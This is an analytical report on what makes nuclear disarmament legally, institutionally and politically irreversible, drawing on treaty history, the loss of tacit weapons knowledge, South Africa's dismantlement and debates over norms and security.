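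### The test ban and New START

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear test explosions. It has no end date and allows withdrawal on six months' notice. It has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, and Rauf lists nine that have not, including China and the United States. Russia joined them in November 2023, when President Putin signed a law revoking its 2000 ratification.

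Because the treaty was not in force, its withdrawal clause did not apply, so Russia did not have to give six months' notice or cite extraordinary events. The Vienna Convention has no specific rule on revoking a ratification before a treaty takes effect. As a signatory, Russia must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A nuclear explosion would be the clearest example of such an act. But Russia can end that duty by making clear that it no longer intends to become a party.

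The test ban does not require states to dismantle anything, and Russia had kept its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, so it had no destroyed equipment to restore. Even so, the ban has been respected for longer than some binding treaties have lasted, although it has never been in force. Rauf wrote in May 2026 that no party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998, though the United States had accused China of very small ones, which China denied.

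New START expired in February 2026 without either side having to give notice or a reason. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it for no more than five. They used the full extension in 2021, so keeping its limits in force after 2026 would have required a new agreement. The treaty also had a supreme-interests clause that allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, but neither side used it.

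Russia had already stopped taking part in February 2023, when it announced that it was suspending New START. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. This dispute made little practical difference, because the United States could not force Russia to admit inspectors and responded by withholding its own data. Russia remained legally bound for the treaty's last three years but did not fully meet its obligations.

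New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties destroyed some launchers to meet these limits. The treaty did not require them to dismantle any warheads, and they stored many of those they removed from missiles. The United States met part of its limit by disabling some submarine launch tubes, and Russia complained that the work could be undone.

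| | INF Treaty | Test-ban treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited, but never in force | Ten years, plus up to five |
| How the commitment ended | American withdrawal, August 2019 | Russia revoked its ratification, November 2023 | Expiry, February 2026 |
| Notice required | Six months | None | None |
| What stayed destroyed | 2,692 missiles | Nothing, since the treaty required no destruction | Eliminated launchers |
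| What the states still had | Nuclear devices, similar missiles and the industry to make more | Test sites and warhead laboratories | Stored warheads and some convertible launchers |

### Surplus material under voluntary safeguards

The treaties above governed weapons and tests, but governments have used a different kind of agreement for surplus fissile material. Each nuclear-weapon state has a "voluntary offer" agreement with the IAEA, under which it chooses the civil facilities and material that inspectors may check. In 1995, as SIPRI recounts, parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that material moved from military to peaceful use should come under these agreements "as soon as practicable". The United States submitted some of its excess defence material to IAEA inspection to make it unavailable for further military use, and paid for the inspections.

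The United States may at any time remove a facility from its list of those open to IAEA inspection. Its safeguards agreement also excludes activities of direct significance to national security and does not limit what the country may do with its nuclear material. A state with such an agreement can therefore place surplus plutonium under IAEA inspection, withdraw it later and use it in a weapon without breaching the agreement.

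Two groups of non-nuclear-weapon states have objected. The New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, complained in 2012 that surplus material could "still be withdrawn from safeguards and used in the development of nuclear weapons". Norway and the United Kingdom report the coalition's view that a nuclear-weapon state may decide what to submit to safeguards, but the submission must then be irrevocable. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose members include American allies such as Germany and Japan, argued in 2013 that some voluntary agreements were inconsistent with action 2 of the 2010 plan because they let a state return material to military use and take facilities off the list.

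The nuclear-weapon states can reply that these agreements were never meant to secure disarmament. When the United States and the United Kingdom first offered them in 1967, they wanted to show that inspections would not put the civil industries of non-nuclear-weapon states at a commercial disadvantage. Inspectors could demonstrate this even if the owner was free to withdraw its material. But this defence became weaker when the parties agreed to use the same agreements for surplus weapon material. An arrangement that a state may leave at will cannot guarantee that the material stays "permanently outside military programmes", the standard the parties set in 2000 and 2010.

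A state can limit its own right to withdraw material from safeguards. In 1998 the United Kingdom announced that it would no longer withdraw fissile material for use in nuclear weapons, and that future withdrawals would involve only small quantities unsuitable for explosives. This answered much of the objection in practice but did not change the agreement, so a later British government could adopt a different policy without amending it.

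Action 30 of the 2010 plan does not resolve the complaint either. It calls for safeguards on more peaceful facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, but under the same voluntary agreements. More material would come under inspection, but the state could still withdraw it. Making every submission irrevocable would prevent this, but governments might then submit less. Each nuclear-weapon state decides what counts as surplus, so a cautious defence ministry could declare a smaller amount.

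### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 sought a stronger commitment. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* explains that voluntary offers could already cover unclassified plutonium and uranium, so the United States, Russia and the IAEA concentrated on weapon material in classified forms.

The planners intended Russia and the United States to submit material irreversibly and for an indefinite period, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who had headed the IAEA office responsible for the project. While the project was still under way, Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, also discussed material already processed into a form that revealed no secrets, and linked its inspection to an undertaking that it "cannot be re-used". Under this design, a state would choose what to submit but could not take it back, which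 is what the New Agenda Coalition later asked for.

No state ever accepted that obligation. Between 1999 and 2001 the three parties negotiated a model agreement. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an abstract on the project's legal framework for an IAEA symposium, says the model could still serve as a basis for agreements between the agency and individual nuclear-weapon states. But a model creates no duties until a state signs an agreement based on it. The parties also set no target for how much material the two states would submit. Mayhew and colleagues add that the question of irreversibility "remained outstanding" when the initiative ended, partly because the parties could not agree on how to authenticate the inspection equipment.

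The equipment was designed to measure radiation from a closed container and report only whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold. An "information barrier" would keep the detailed measurements from the inspectors. The host state would want to examine the equipment, by methods it would not disclose, before allowing it into a secret site. The IAEA could not then easily tell whether anyone had altered it. If the state rejected a device, it would not say why and might not return it.

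This technical problem affected the legal commitment because a promise never to take material back is worth more if inspectors can tell whether the material is still there. If a state could have altered the equipment to give a positive result for any object, it could replace a pit with a substitute without inspectors noticing. An indefinite commitment also needs indefinite funding. The IAEA considered voluntary contributions and several compulsory arrangements, including a special fund and its regular budget.

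A state may find it easier to give up the right to recover a particular stock of material than the right to leave a disarmament treaty, because it can still respond to a new threat with its other weapons and material. If it irrevocably submits five tonnes of plutonium, it loses the use of only those five tonnes, which limits the commitment's effect.

### A binding duty to eliminate all nuclear weapons

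Many governments believe that legal obligations make disarmament much harder to reverse. In the survey by Mayhew and colleagues, officials from both classes of state mostly said that a binding treaty with verification would give the most confidence that a state would not reverse a step. One official wanted everything codified as early as possible, because states may do whatever the law does not forbid. Another respondent called political declarations "instantaneously reversible".

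The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to eliminate its weapons programme under "a legally binding, time-bound plan", but it also lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice (text reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

States have left binding agreements before, which is a serious objection to relying on such a duty. The INF Treaty is the closest precedent because it required two nuclear-weapon states to eliminate a whole class of missiles. They had done so by 1991. After that, only the duty not to make new missiles still restrained them, and it ended with the treaty. Russia also formally left the plutonium agreement, another binding commitment, in 2025.

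These cases do not prove that a treaty on total elimination would fail in the same way. The United States and Russia left agreements that covered part of their arsenals while they still had thousands of warheads, so neither had to fear being defenceless if the other left too. A state leaving a treaty on total elimination would be bringing nuclear weapons back into a world that had none. Mayhew and colleagues argue that the strongest deterrent would be the prospect of others rearming in response, which would soon cancel the first state's advantage. But a state that feared it was about to be attacked might still value a lead of a few months.

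The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record, with one attempted withdrawal among its 191 parties. But most of those parties never had nuclear weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence that a state that once had hundreds would stay disarmed. They also have political reasons to remain, so the law alone cannot explain why they do.

Enforcement would be harder against the states with the largest arsenals. John Carlson, quoted by Mayhew and colleagues, says that a government considering a violation will ask whether others would detect it, formally find a breach, and act on the finding. The IAEA can help detect a breach and can report it to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone, and sanctions did not stop North Korea. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the Council's permanent members, so any of them could veto action against itself. Ian Anthony has therefore argued that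 a disarmament agreement would have to address how the Council works and make disarmed status an absolute legal requirement.

A binding duty not to rearm would still fill a gap in current law. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, the United Kingdom would remain one even after dismantling its last warhead. Article II's ban on making nuclear weapons would not apply to it, nor would the duty to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. If it later built new warheads, other parties could argue that it had violated its article VI duty to pursue disarmament in good faith, but they could not point to a clear prohibition.

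Governments and specialists have not agreed on how to close this gap. Participants at the 2024 Wilton Park conference disagreed about how a nuclear-weapon state would become a non-nuclear-weapon state. Most of the non-nuclear-weapon states that Mayhew and colleagues surveyed thought the treaty would need an amendment requiring every state to accept full safeguards after disarmament, while the three nuclear-weapon states surveyed each gave a different answer. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block such an amendment. A disarming state could instead accept a ban on rebuilding in a separate treaty, but negotiators would again have to decide whether to include a right to withdraw.

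## Institutional irreversibility: laboratories, skills and organisations

Disarmament is institutionally irreversible to the extent that the organisations, skills and budgets behind the weapons no longer exist. A government that wants to build warheads again, and has the fissile material and the legal right to do so, might still need years to assemble a competent workforce.

Official texts seldom mention this obstacle. In 2000 and 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty linked irreversibility to arsenals, reductions and surplus material, but not to laboratories or their staff. Specialists usually cover it under another heading, such as "technical" or "societal". An exception is Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which came from a research programme funded by the British and Norwegian governments.

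### Taking a weapons complex apart

Ritchie begins from the point that a nuclear arsenal does not last by itself. Somebody has to fund the programmes, modernise the sites, write the manuals, train recruits, refurbish the warheads and keep politicians interested. He borrows from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technology and society shape each other, and describes a weapons complex as a network of four elements:

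- materials, such as factories and tools
- competencies, meaning what people know how to do
- meanings, or beliefs about what the weapons are for
- institutions, meaning organisations and their routines.

On this view, disarmament is the "unmaking" of the network, and the links between its elements break first. When a government stops making warheads, the factory, the machinists and the manuals still exist but no longer work together. Ritchie adopts the term "weak decline" for this condition because a government can reconnect the elements fairly easily. In "strong decline", the elements themselves are lost because the tools have been scrapped and the machinists have died or forgotten their craft.

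A government can dismantle its nuclear weapons complex deliberately, by removing the infrastructure, or let it shrink through neglect. Ritchie identifies four processes that make the result harder to reverse. The links between parts of the complex break, people come to see the weapons differently, core activities stop for long enough that unwritten skills fade, and governments create new organisations to manage the end of the weapons programme. The change in perception is a political obstacle in the terms used here, while the other three processes are at least partly institutional.

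No established nuclear-armed state has disarmed, so Ritchie looks for these processes in the United States after the Cold War. In the 1990s senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, and the armed services had no dedicated nuclear career track. The Pentagon folded its Defense Nuclear Agency into a new body that had four core missions, only one of which was nuclear weapons. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado ended production of the W88 warhead, and one official estimated that moving the lost capabilities elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Safety violations stopped uranium processing at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in 1994, and it restarted only late in the decade. Critics called this "self-imposed structural disarmament".

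Congress responded by ordering several studies of how to retain expertise. The government also invested heavily in the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses laboratory experiments and computer simulation to maintain warheads without exploding any. The episode is good evidence that neglect can damage a weapons complex even when the government intends to keep thousands of warheads, and that a rich state can stop the damage if it notices in time.

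The repair may be incomplete. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research institute, argues that extending the life of old warheads exercises only a few of the designers' skills at a time and that others have atrophied. This diagnosis supports the institute's case for new or prototype warhead programmes to train the next generation.

### Readiness to test

Nuclear testing is Ritchie's most telling case because the United States stopped testing but tried to keep the ability to resume. After the last American test in 1992, President Clinton directed the Department of Energy to stay able to conduct another within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists to call on. In 2017 the department listed lead times of 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented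 one, and 60 months for one to develop a new capability.

These preparations seem to have been inadequate. A 2021 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study cited by Ritchie found that the United States would struggle to meet the deadlines because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force listed 15 specialties that a test team needs, from nuclear design to drilling into the site afterwards.

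Ritchie infers that a disarmed state would find it very hard to keep the remnants of a weapons complex permanently ready. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The United States had little need for another nuclear test because it had simulations and a large tested stockpile, so low priority could explain its poor readiness. A state whose security depended on being able to rebuild its weapons might work harder to stay ready.

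Some people want states to deliberately maintain the capacity to produce nuclear weapons after disarmament. A Hudson Institute study uses the term "countervailing reconstitution" for this idea, which is close to Jonathan Schell's. If the Nevada experience is a guide, states would have to keep staff in practice as well as preserve buildings. Other governments might find the practice hard to distinguish from preparation to rearm.

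### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

The usual objection to disarmament through the loss of weapons knowledge is that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Mayhew and colleagues accept a version of this objection, arguing that institutions may be easy to dismantle but that eliminating the knowledge behind a weapons programme is "virtually impossible". The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) partly disagree. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that if designers stop work and train no successors, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense.

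Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can write down, store and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. The version of the essay reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which people learn by trying rather than from a textbook. Because tacit knowledge passes from person to person, it can be lost if no one practises it, even if the explicit knowledge survives in libraries. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a state could still build nuclear weapons, but it would have to relearn much of the work by trial and error.

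The length of a hiring gap matters because a laboratory's ability to pass on design skills shrinks well before its last expert dies. Suppose a laboratory has 200 designers, spread evenly across 40-year careers, and stops hiring. After 20 years, 100 are still of working age. After 40 years, none are, although some retired designers could still teach. The ability to pass on the skill shrinks faster if the remaining designers do other work and get out of practice.

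MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three bodies of evidence, one of which is the wartime history of Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

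The second is a set of interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories about how designers work. Many designers worried about having to certify warheads by computer simulation alone, because they had used tests to check one another's judgement. They know the work better than anyone, but people whose jobs depend on a skill have a reason to call it irreplaceable. The interviews also covered only unclassified matters.

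The history of other countries' programmes is harder to dismiss. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union and the United Kingdom both set out to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi judge that both came closer to reinventing it than to copying it. Both countries succeeded, so a lack of tacit knowledge delayed them but did not stop them.

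Records and simulations would outlast the designers, and a disarmed state might keep decades of test data and far better computers than the wartime laboratory had. It would still need people who could interpret the data and simulations. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists trying to train successors through simulated testing, and wondering how to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s "long buried in dusty filing cabinets". They had this difficulty even though their laboratories were still working and experienced colleagues were nearby. A state could destroy its records and codes to reduce what survives, although it could never prove that no copy remained.

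MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that relevant skills also come from civil nuclear power and from non-nuclear military technology. Chemists who handle plutonium for reactor fuel, for example, have some of the knowledge needed in a pit factory. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, says that making a bomb requires, among other things, institutions that can build and manage a large construction project. Any industrial state has such institutions. Ritchie points out that the British civil and military nuclear industries are deeply entangled, so it is unclear how much of the civil industry a government would have to dismantle before the weapons skills disappeared.

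The strongest objection to the uninvention argument is that a state need not recover its most advanced designs. Most modern warheads use implosion, which has to crush the pit evenly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima used the simpler gun method, firing one piece of uranium into another. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that there may be simple routes to a crude but workable weapon. South Africa's programme is a good test of how much skill such a route requires.

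### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Waldo Stumpf of the state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, and he wanted his detailed account (Stumpf 1995) to show that the work was complete.

After a feasibility study in 1974, the government approved the development of a nuclear explosive, at first officially for peaceful uses. By 1977 the AEC had completed a full-scale gun-type device but had no highly enriched uranium for it. Construction of the enrichment plant, known as the Y Plant, had begun in 1971, and the plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. A second, smaller device received uranium in November 1979. The programme cost less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

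For a few simple weapons, fissile material was a greater obstacle than the designers' skill. According to Stumpf, South Africa never tested a device, so nobody showed that its bombs worked. But the gun method is simple enough that Los Alamos did not test it before Hiroshima either. The uninvention argument is stronger for compact missile warheads and thermonuclear weapons, which a state would struggle to design without experience and tests.

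When President F. W. de Klerk took office in September 1989, the government had come to see the weapons as a liability, and he ordered an investigation into dismantling them. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and written instructions to end the programme followed on 26 February. Workers began taking the first device apart in July 1990 and had essentially finished by the end of June 1991. They worked in secret, with a retired academic as independent auditor. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the weapon uranium returned to the AEC in early September, days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

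| Part of the capability | What South Africa did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Six completed devices | Dismantled them | No weapons |
| Highly enriched uranium | Returned it to the AEC | The material, under safeguards |
| Y Plant | Closed it and dismantled the high-enrichment section first | Operating records and experienced staff |
| Larger enrichment plant for reactor fuel | Ran it until March 1995 | Enrichment expertise |
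| Weapons workshops | Converted them to other work | Buildings and general-purpose equipment |
| Drawings and software | Destroyed them, according to the government | What people remembered |
| Two test shafts | Destroyed them under IAEA supervision | No prepared test site |

IAEA inspectors arrived in South Africa in November 1991, before the government had admitted that the bombs had existed. To establish whether the country had declared all its nuclear material, they had to compare the uranium that had entered the Y Plant over more than a decade with what had come out. The plant's waste, over 270 cylinders of depleted uranium, contained more uranium-235 than its highly enriched product did, and nobody had measured the waste precisely. A small error in measuring it could have hidden enough material for a weapon. The inspectors spent 21 months checking the plant's operating records against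 the declaration.

De Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine the former programme. In September the agency's General Conference accepted the findings that the declaration was complete and that South Africa had dismantled the weapons. The inspectors had not watched the dismantling, so they had to work out afterwards how it had been done.

*South Africa* (2023), an archived report from the time of the 1993 inspections, reports that the government said it had already destroyed its weapon drawings and computer software. Destroying designs makes rebuilding harder, but the IAEA could check the uranium only because the AEC had kept its production records. A disarming state should therefore destroy the documents that explain how to build a weapon and keep those that show how much material it made, although some documents will do both.

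Stumpf reports more about the buildings and the material than about the people. The AEC continued its civil work, so some of its staff could keep using related skills. Demolition could not remove what they knew, but in 1993 South Africa made it a crime for any citizen to help develop nuclear weapons. Ageing has since done more to reduce the available expertise. Somebody who was 30 when the programme ended in 1990 turned 66 in 2026, so few of the designers can still be of working age, though the two-generation gap MacKenzie and Spinardi refer to has not yet passed.

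After disarming, South Africa also kept much of the capability it would have needed to make new material. In 1995 the AEC was building a laser enrichment project in the cleared part of the Y Plant, under safeguards and for low enrichment only. The country still had a research reactor and two power reactors. Its larger enrichment plant had a capacity of 300,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. At 193 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, that was enough in theory for about 55 warheads a year with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each, compared with fewer than one a year during the weapons programme. To make weapon-grade uranium, the operators would have had to modify the plant extensively while inspectors were in the country. They closed it because its fuel was too expensive in an oversupplied market, and this commercial decision removed far more enrichment capacity than the decision to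 disarm.

South Africa shows that a government can dissolve a small weapons organisation in less than two years. Its experience is weaker evidence about the five nuclear-weapon states, whose laboratories employ thousands of people and have designed far more complex warheads. Those states have larger organisations to dismantle and more specialised skills that could be lost.

### International bodies that guard what a state gave up

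"Institutional irreversibility" can also refer to the presence of an international body rather than the absence of a laboratory. The body holds or monitors what a state has surrendered, so that the state cannot take it back without a confrontation. Ritchie includes such bodies in the "governance of termination", the new arrangements that governments create to manage the end of an old system. His examples include the organisation that prepares for the test-ban treaty and its network of monitoring stations.

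Ritchie also describes the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, a set of joint projects through which the United States helped the former Soviet states to secure or eliminate weapons from the early 1990s. Science centres in Moscow and Kyiv gave former weapons scientists civil research to do. Another initiative tried to bring commercial employers to Russia's closed nuclear cities. From 2002, another project worked to shut old plutonium reactors and replace them with fossil-fuel power stations. Ritchie judges that the projects aimed directly at weapons and material were among the more successful.

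Supporting weapons scientists can slow the loss of weapons skills. A salary in Moscow gave a designer less reason to sell his skills abroad, as intended, but it could also keep him among former colleagues whom the Russian government might one day recall. This mattered little at the time because Russia was keeping its arsenal. A state giving up all its weapons would do better to move designers into unrelated work and disperse the teams.

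Once a country's design team has dispersed, nobody has to pay to keep it dispersed, whereas an international inspectorate needs money, trained staff, equipment and access every year. By Ritchie's own reasoning, the inspectorate is a network that people have to hold together, and it will decay if its members lose interest.

Whether an international body can keep guarding nuclear material after losing one member's support depends partly on where the material is. The IAEA monitors South Africa's uranium, but South Africa holds it. If the government left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and expelled the inspectors, it would still have the uranium. If an international body held the material in another country, the government would have to seize it or persuade the host to hand it over. Members could strengthen the body by funding it years in advance and requiring broad agreement before it released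 any material. These rules would protect it against one hostile government, but not if most of its members, or the few that provide most of its money, decided to abandon it. The material it had only monitored would then be available again, although the reactors it had helped to demolish would still be gone.

An inspectorate in a disarmed world would also need some of the knowledge that disarmament is supposed to erode. Inspectors have to recognise a warhead component, or an experiment that makes sense only as weapons research. Inspectors will become less able to do this if every designer retires without a successor, but an inspectorate that trains its own specialists will preserve a small group who could help a government to rearm. Mayhew and colleagues describe disarmament as a process that states must maintain long after the weapons and factories have gone, and deciding who may keep this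 knowledge would be part of that work.

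## Political irreversibility: motives, norms and public commitment

A state with reactors, retired weapon designers and the right to leave its treaties may stay disarmed for decades because its leaders do not want nuclear weapons. Disarmament is politically irreversible to the extent that leaders and publics do not want to reverse it, or expect the political damage from reversal to outweigh the benefit. A government that has lost interest in the weapons does not need to be deterred, but one that wants them and fears losing its allies or its trade will hold back only while that fear lasts.

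### Détente as an "irreversible process"

The oldest use of "irreversible" in arms control was political. In the 1970s, two decades before Clinton and Yeltsin set up their working group, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and American leaders discussed "the transformation of détente into an irreversible process". They saw reciprocal arms limits as one way to make this easing of tension between the superpowers last. Presumably each agreement would give both governments more to lose from a return to confrontation.

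Détente did not last. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT II's limits after their relations worsened, probably because each still preferred limits to an open arms race. This lasted until 1986, when the United States exceeded them. The collapse of a good political relationship therefore does not always lead a government to reverse a commitment, because it may have other reasons to keep it.

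### Weapons that lose their value

There are two competing explanations of what would keep a disarmed state from wanting its weapons back. According to the normative account, nuclear weapons matter to a country because its people associate them with safety, status or national character, and these beliefs can change. If they change enough, people at home and abroad would see rebuilding the weapons as shameful and be disgusted by a leader who proposed it.

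Walker (2020), in *On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)reversibility*, argues that a disarming state would have to detach the weapons from its identity and change the story it tells the public about them. He expects this to be harder for a nuclear-armed state than for one that never had the weapons, because its agencies have lived with the weapons for so long. He also cites an argument by George Perkovich and James Acton that people who already own something value it more than people who never had it.

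Walker uses Britain as his example of motives that go beyond security. The government defended the replacement of its Trident nuclear forces as insurance against an uncertain future. He thinks the stronger reasons were the wish to remain a great power, the special relationship with the United States, and the difficulty of closing a long-established enterprise. If he is right, a safer world would not be enough to make Britain disarm. By the same logic, a disarmed Britain that no longer saw itself as a great power would have fewer reasons to rebuild its nuclear forces.

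Some supporters of this account compare disarmament to the abolition of slavery. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) cites Kjølv Egeland as a critic of its approach. Egeland thinks abolition is a better guide to disarmament than arms control treaties are. The comparison has some force, since hardly any physical obstacle would stop a modern state from reintroducing slavery. But no government fears military defeat if its neighbour reintroduces slavery first, which weakens the comparison.

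Wilton Park's *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) reports that conference participants named confidence and stigmatisation as the two main social conditions for irreversible disarmament. They wanted social psychologists to study how a stigma against possessing nuclear weapons might form. The report also warns that governments may resist such a stigma, perhaps successfully.

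There is evidence of resistance to the disarmament norm. As World Politics Review points out, the "nuclear taboo" has always applied to using nuclear weapons, not to possessing them, and no nuclear-armed state has signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. An essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, calls the norm "deeply contested" and finds that governments are making nuclear weapons legitimate again in their security policies. Rebecca Davis Gibbons replies that powerful states often react against a norm as it takes hold. That may be true, but if both acceptance and backlash count as signs of progress, it is hard to know what evidence would count against the account.

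Public shame also affects some governments more than others. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships, and a Carnegie Endowment article on the prohibition treaty makes a similar point about undemocratic governments. If this is right, a democracy might hesitate to disarm even when its own public strongly opposed the weapons, because it could not count on public opposition to restrain a dictatorship.

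### States that feel safe

On the security account, governments build nuclear weapons because they face threats they cannot meet in other ways, and they stay disarmed only while they feel safe. Christopher Ford, a former American official, argues in the New Paradigms Forum critique of irreversibility that a state would be mad to give up the option of rearming if it might face a threat to its existence and had no other answer to it. Disarmament is supposed to make people safer, and he sees no moral case for it where it would leave them open to conquest.

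The US government took a similar position in a 2018 working paper, quoted by Walker, for the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It argued that a world without nuclear weapons will be possible only when all states conclude, based on their own view of the threats, that they no longer need them. Walker objects that this moves all the blame for possessing nuclear weapons from national governments to the international system.

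Those who accept this account disagree about whether the result is welcome. Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons made states cautious and wars rarer. Hans Morgenthau and others thought deterrence could restrain governments but left humanity in permanent danger. Both sides attribute the weapons to a world of sovereign states with no authority above them. Walker replies that most states live in that world without the bomb and seem content to do so. He attributes the weapons to relations between particular rivals, which can improve.

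The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies as feeling too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence. It adds that the leaders of nuclear-armed states believe unilateral disarmament would destroy them politically. This fear is about voters and rivals at home, so better security might not remove it.

### The irreversibility paradox

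Rodgers and Williams build their paradox on the point that a government will want a way out of its disarmament commitments if it may later feel threatened. They borrow from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who showed that an arms agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but that inspection may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to attack. Irreversibility involves a similar trade-off. Each government wants the other side's restraint to be permanent, but accepting the same restraint would leave it unable to hedge against new dangers. How much irreversibility it accepts depends on what it expects in the future.

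Domestic politics also encourages states to keep disarmament reversible. Before the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the INF Treaty in 1987, Senator Sam Nunn, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause. Nunn feared that Soviet superiority in tanks might one day require an American nuclear response. Ford argues that the United States would have reduced its deployed forces more slowly in the 1990s if it had not kept a reserve of intact warheads.

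Rodgers and Williams compared six agreements, chosen to differ in their membership, limits and outcomes.

| Agreement | Main commitment | Flexibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Withdrawal clause; no formal verification | Still in force, despite a large Soviet violation |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Withdrawal clause | Ended in 2019 |
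| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons | Neither binding nor verified | Observed for decades, but Washington later called Russia's forces "inconsistent" with them |
| Plutonium agreement, 2000 | Disposal of 34 tonnes by each side | Little freedom to change the method | Suspended in 2016, ended in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Limits on deployed strategic forces | Expiry date, withdrawal clause and free choice of force mix | Expired in 2026 |
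| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions | Civil enrichment allowed | The United States left in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits |

They conclude that the more flexible agreements lasted longer, because governments can accept them at home and adapt them to new conditions. They also call irreversibility "above all, a political exercise", since states join and leave agreements for political reasons.

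The finding about flexibility is weaker than the paradox. The Biological Weapons Convention, the INF Treaty and New START all had the same kind of withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why only the Biological Weapons Convention survives. The INF Treaty had intrusive inspections and no end date, yet it lasted 31 years, about twice as long as New START. The United States abandoned the Iran agreement after three years, although the agreement stopped well short of eliminating Iran's enrichment. Rodgers and Williams themselves call the comparison a "first cut".

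A better explanation for why a flexible agreement lasts may be that its parties do not want to do what it forbids. The Biological Weapons Convention survived even though President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of it. Even in 2022, the best year on record, only 98 of its 185 parties submitted the expected information about their activities. Rodgers and Williams observe that the United States had little interest in a large biological weapons programme and so had little reason to leave. Four nuclear-weapon states have also stopped producing fissile material for weapons. The Russian specialist Pavel Podvig told Rodgers and Williams that these states stopped because they did not need more, not because of any agreement or inspection.

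### South Africa and the Soviet successor states

More than 30 states have started nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten acquired the bomb, according to an essay by Gibbons and Stephen Herzog (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2023). The reasons they list from earlier research for why the others did not are alliances with nuclear-armed states, American pressure, the difficulty of managing a weapons programme, and strong norms. The list gives some support to both accounts, and one of its items is institutional. Few of these cases show what keeps a state disarmed, though, because most of the states had no weapons to give up.

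By the time President F. W. de Klerk ordered the end of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent and Soviet power was receding. De Klerk later told parliament that the deterrent had become unnecessary and was obstructing the country's foreign relations. Many observers suspect that the white government also did not want its successors to inherit the bombs. Ford stresses both the end of the regional communist threat and the change of regime.

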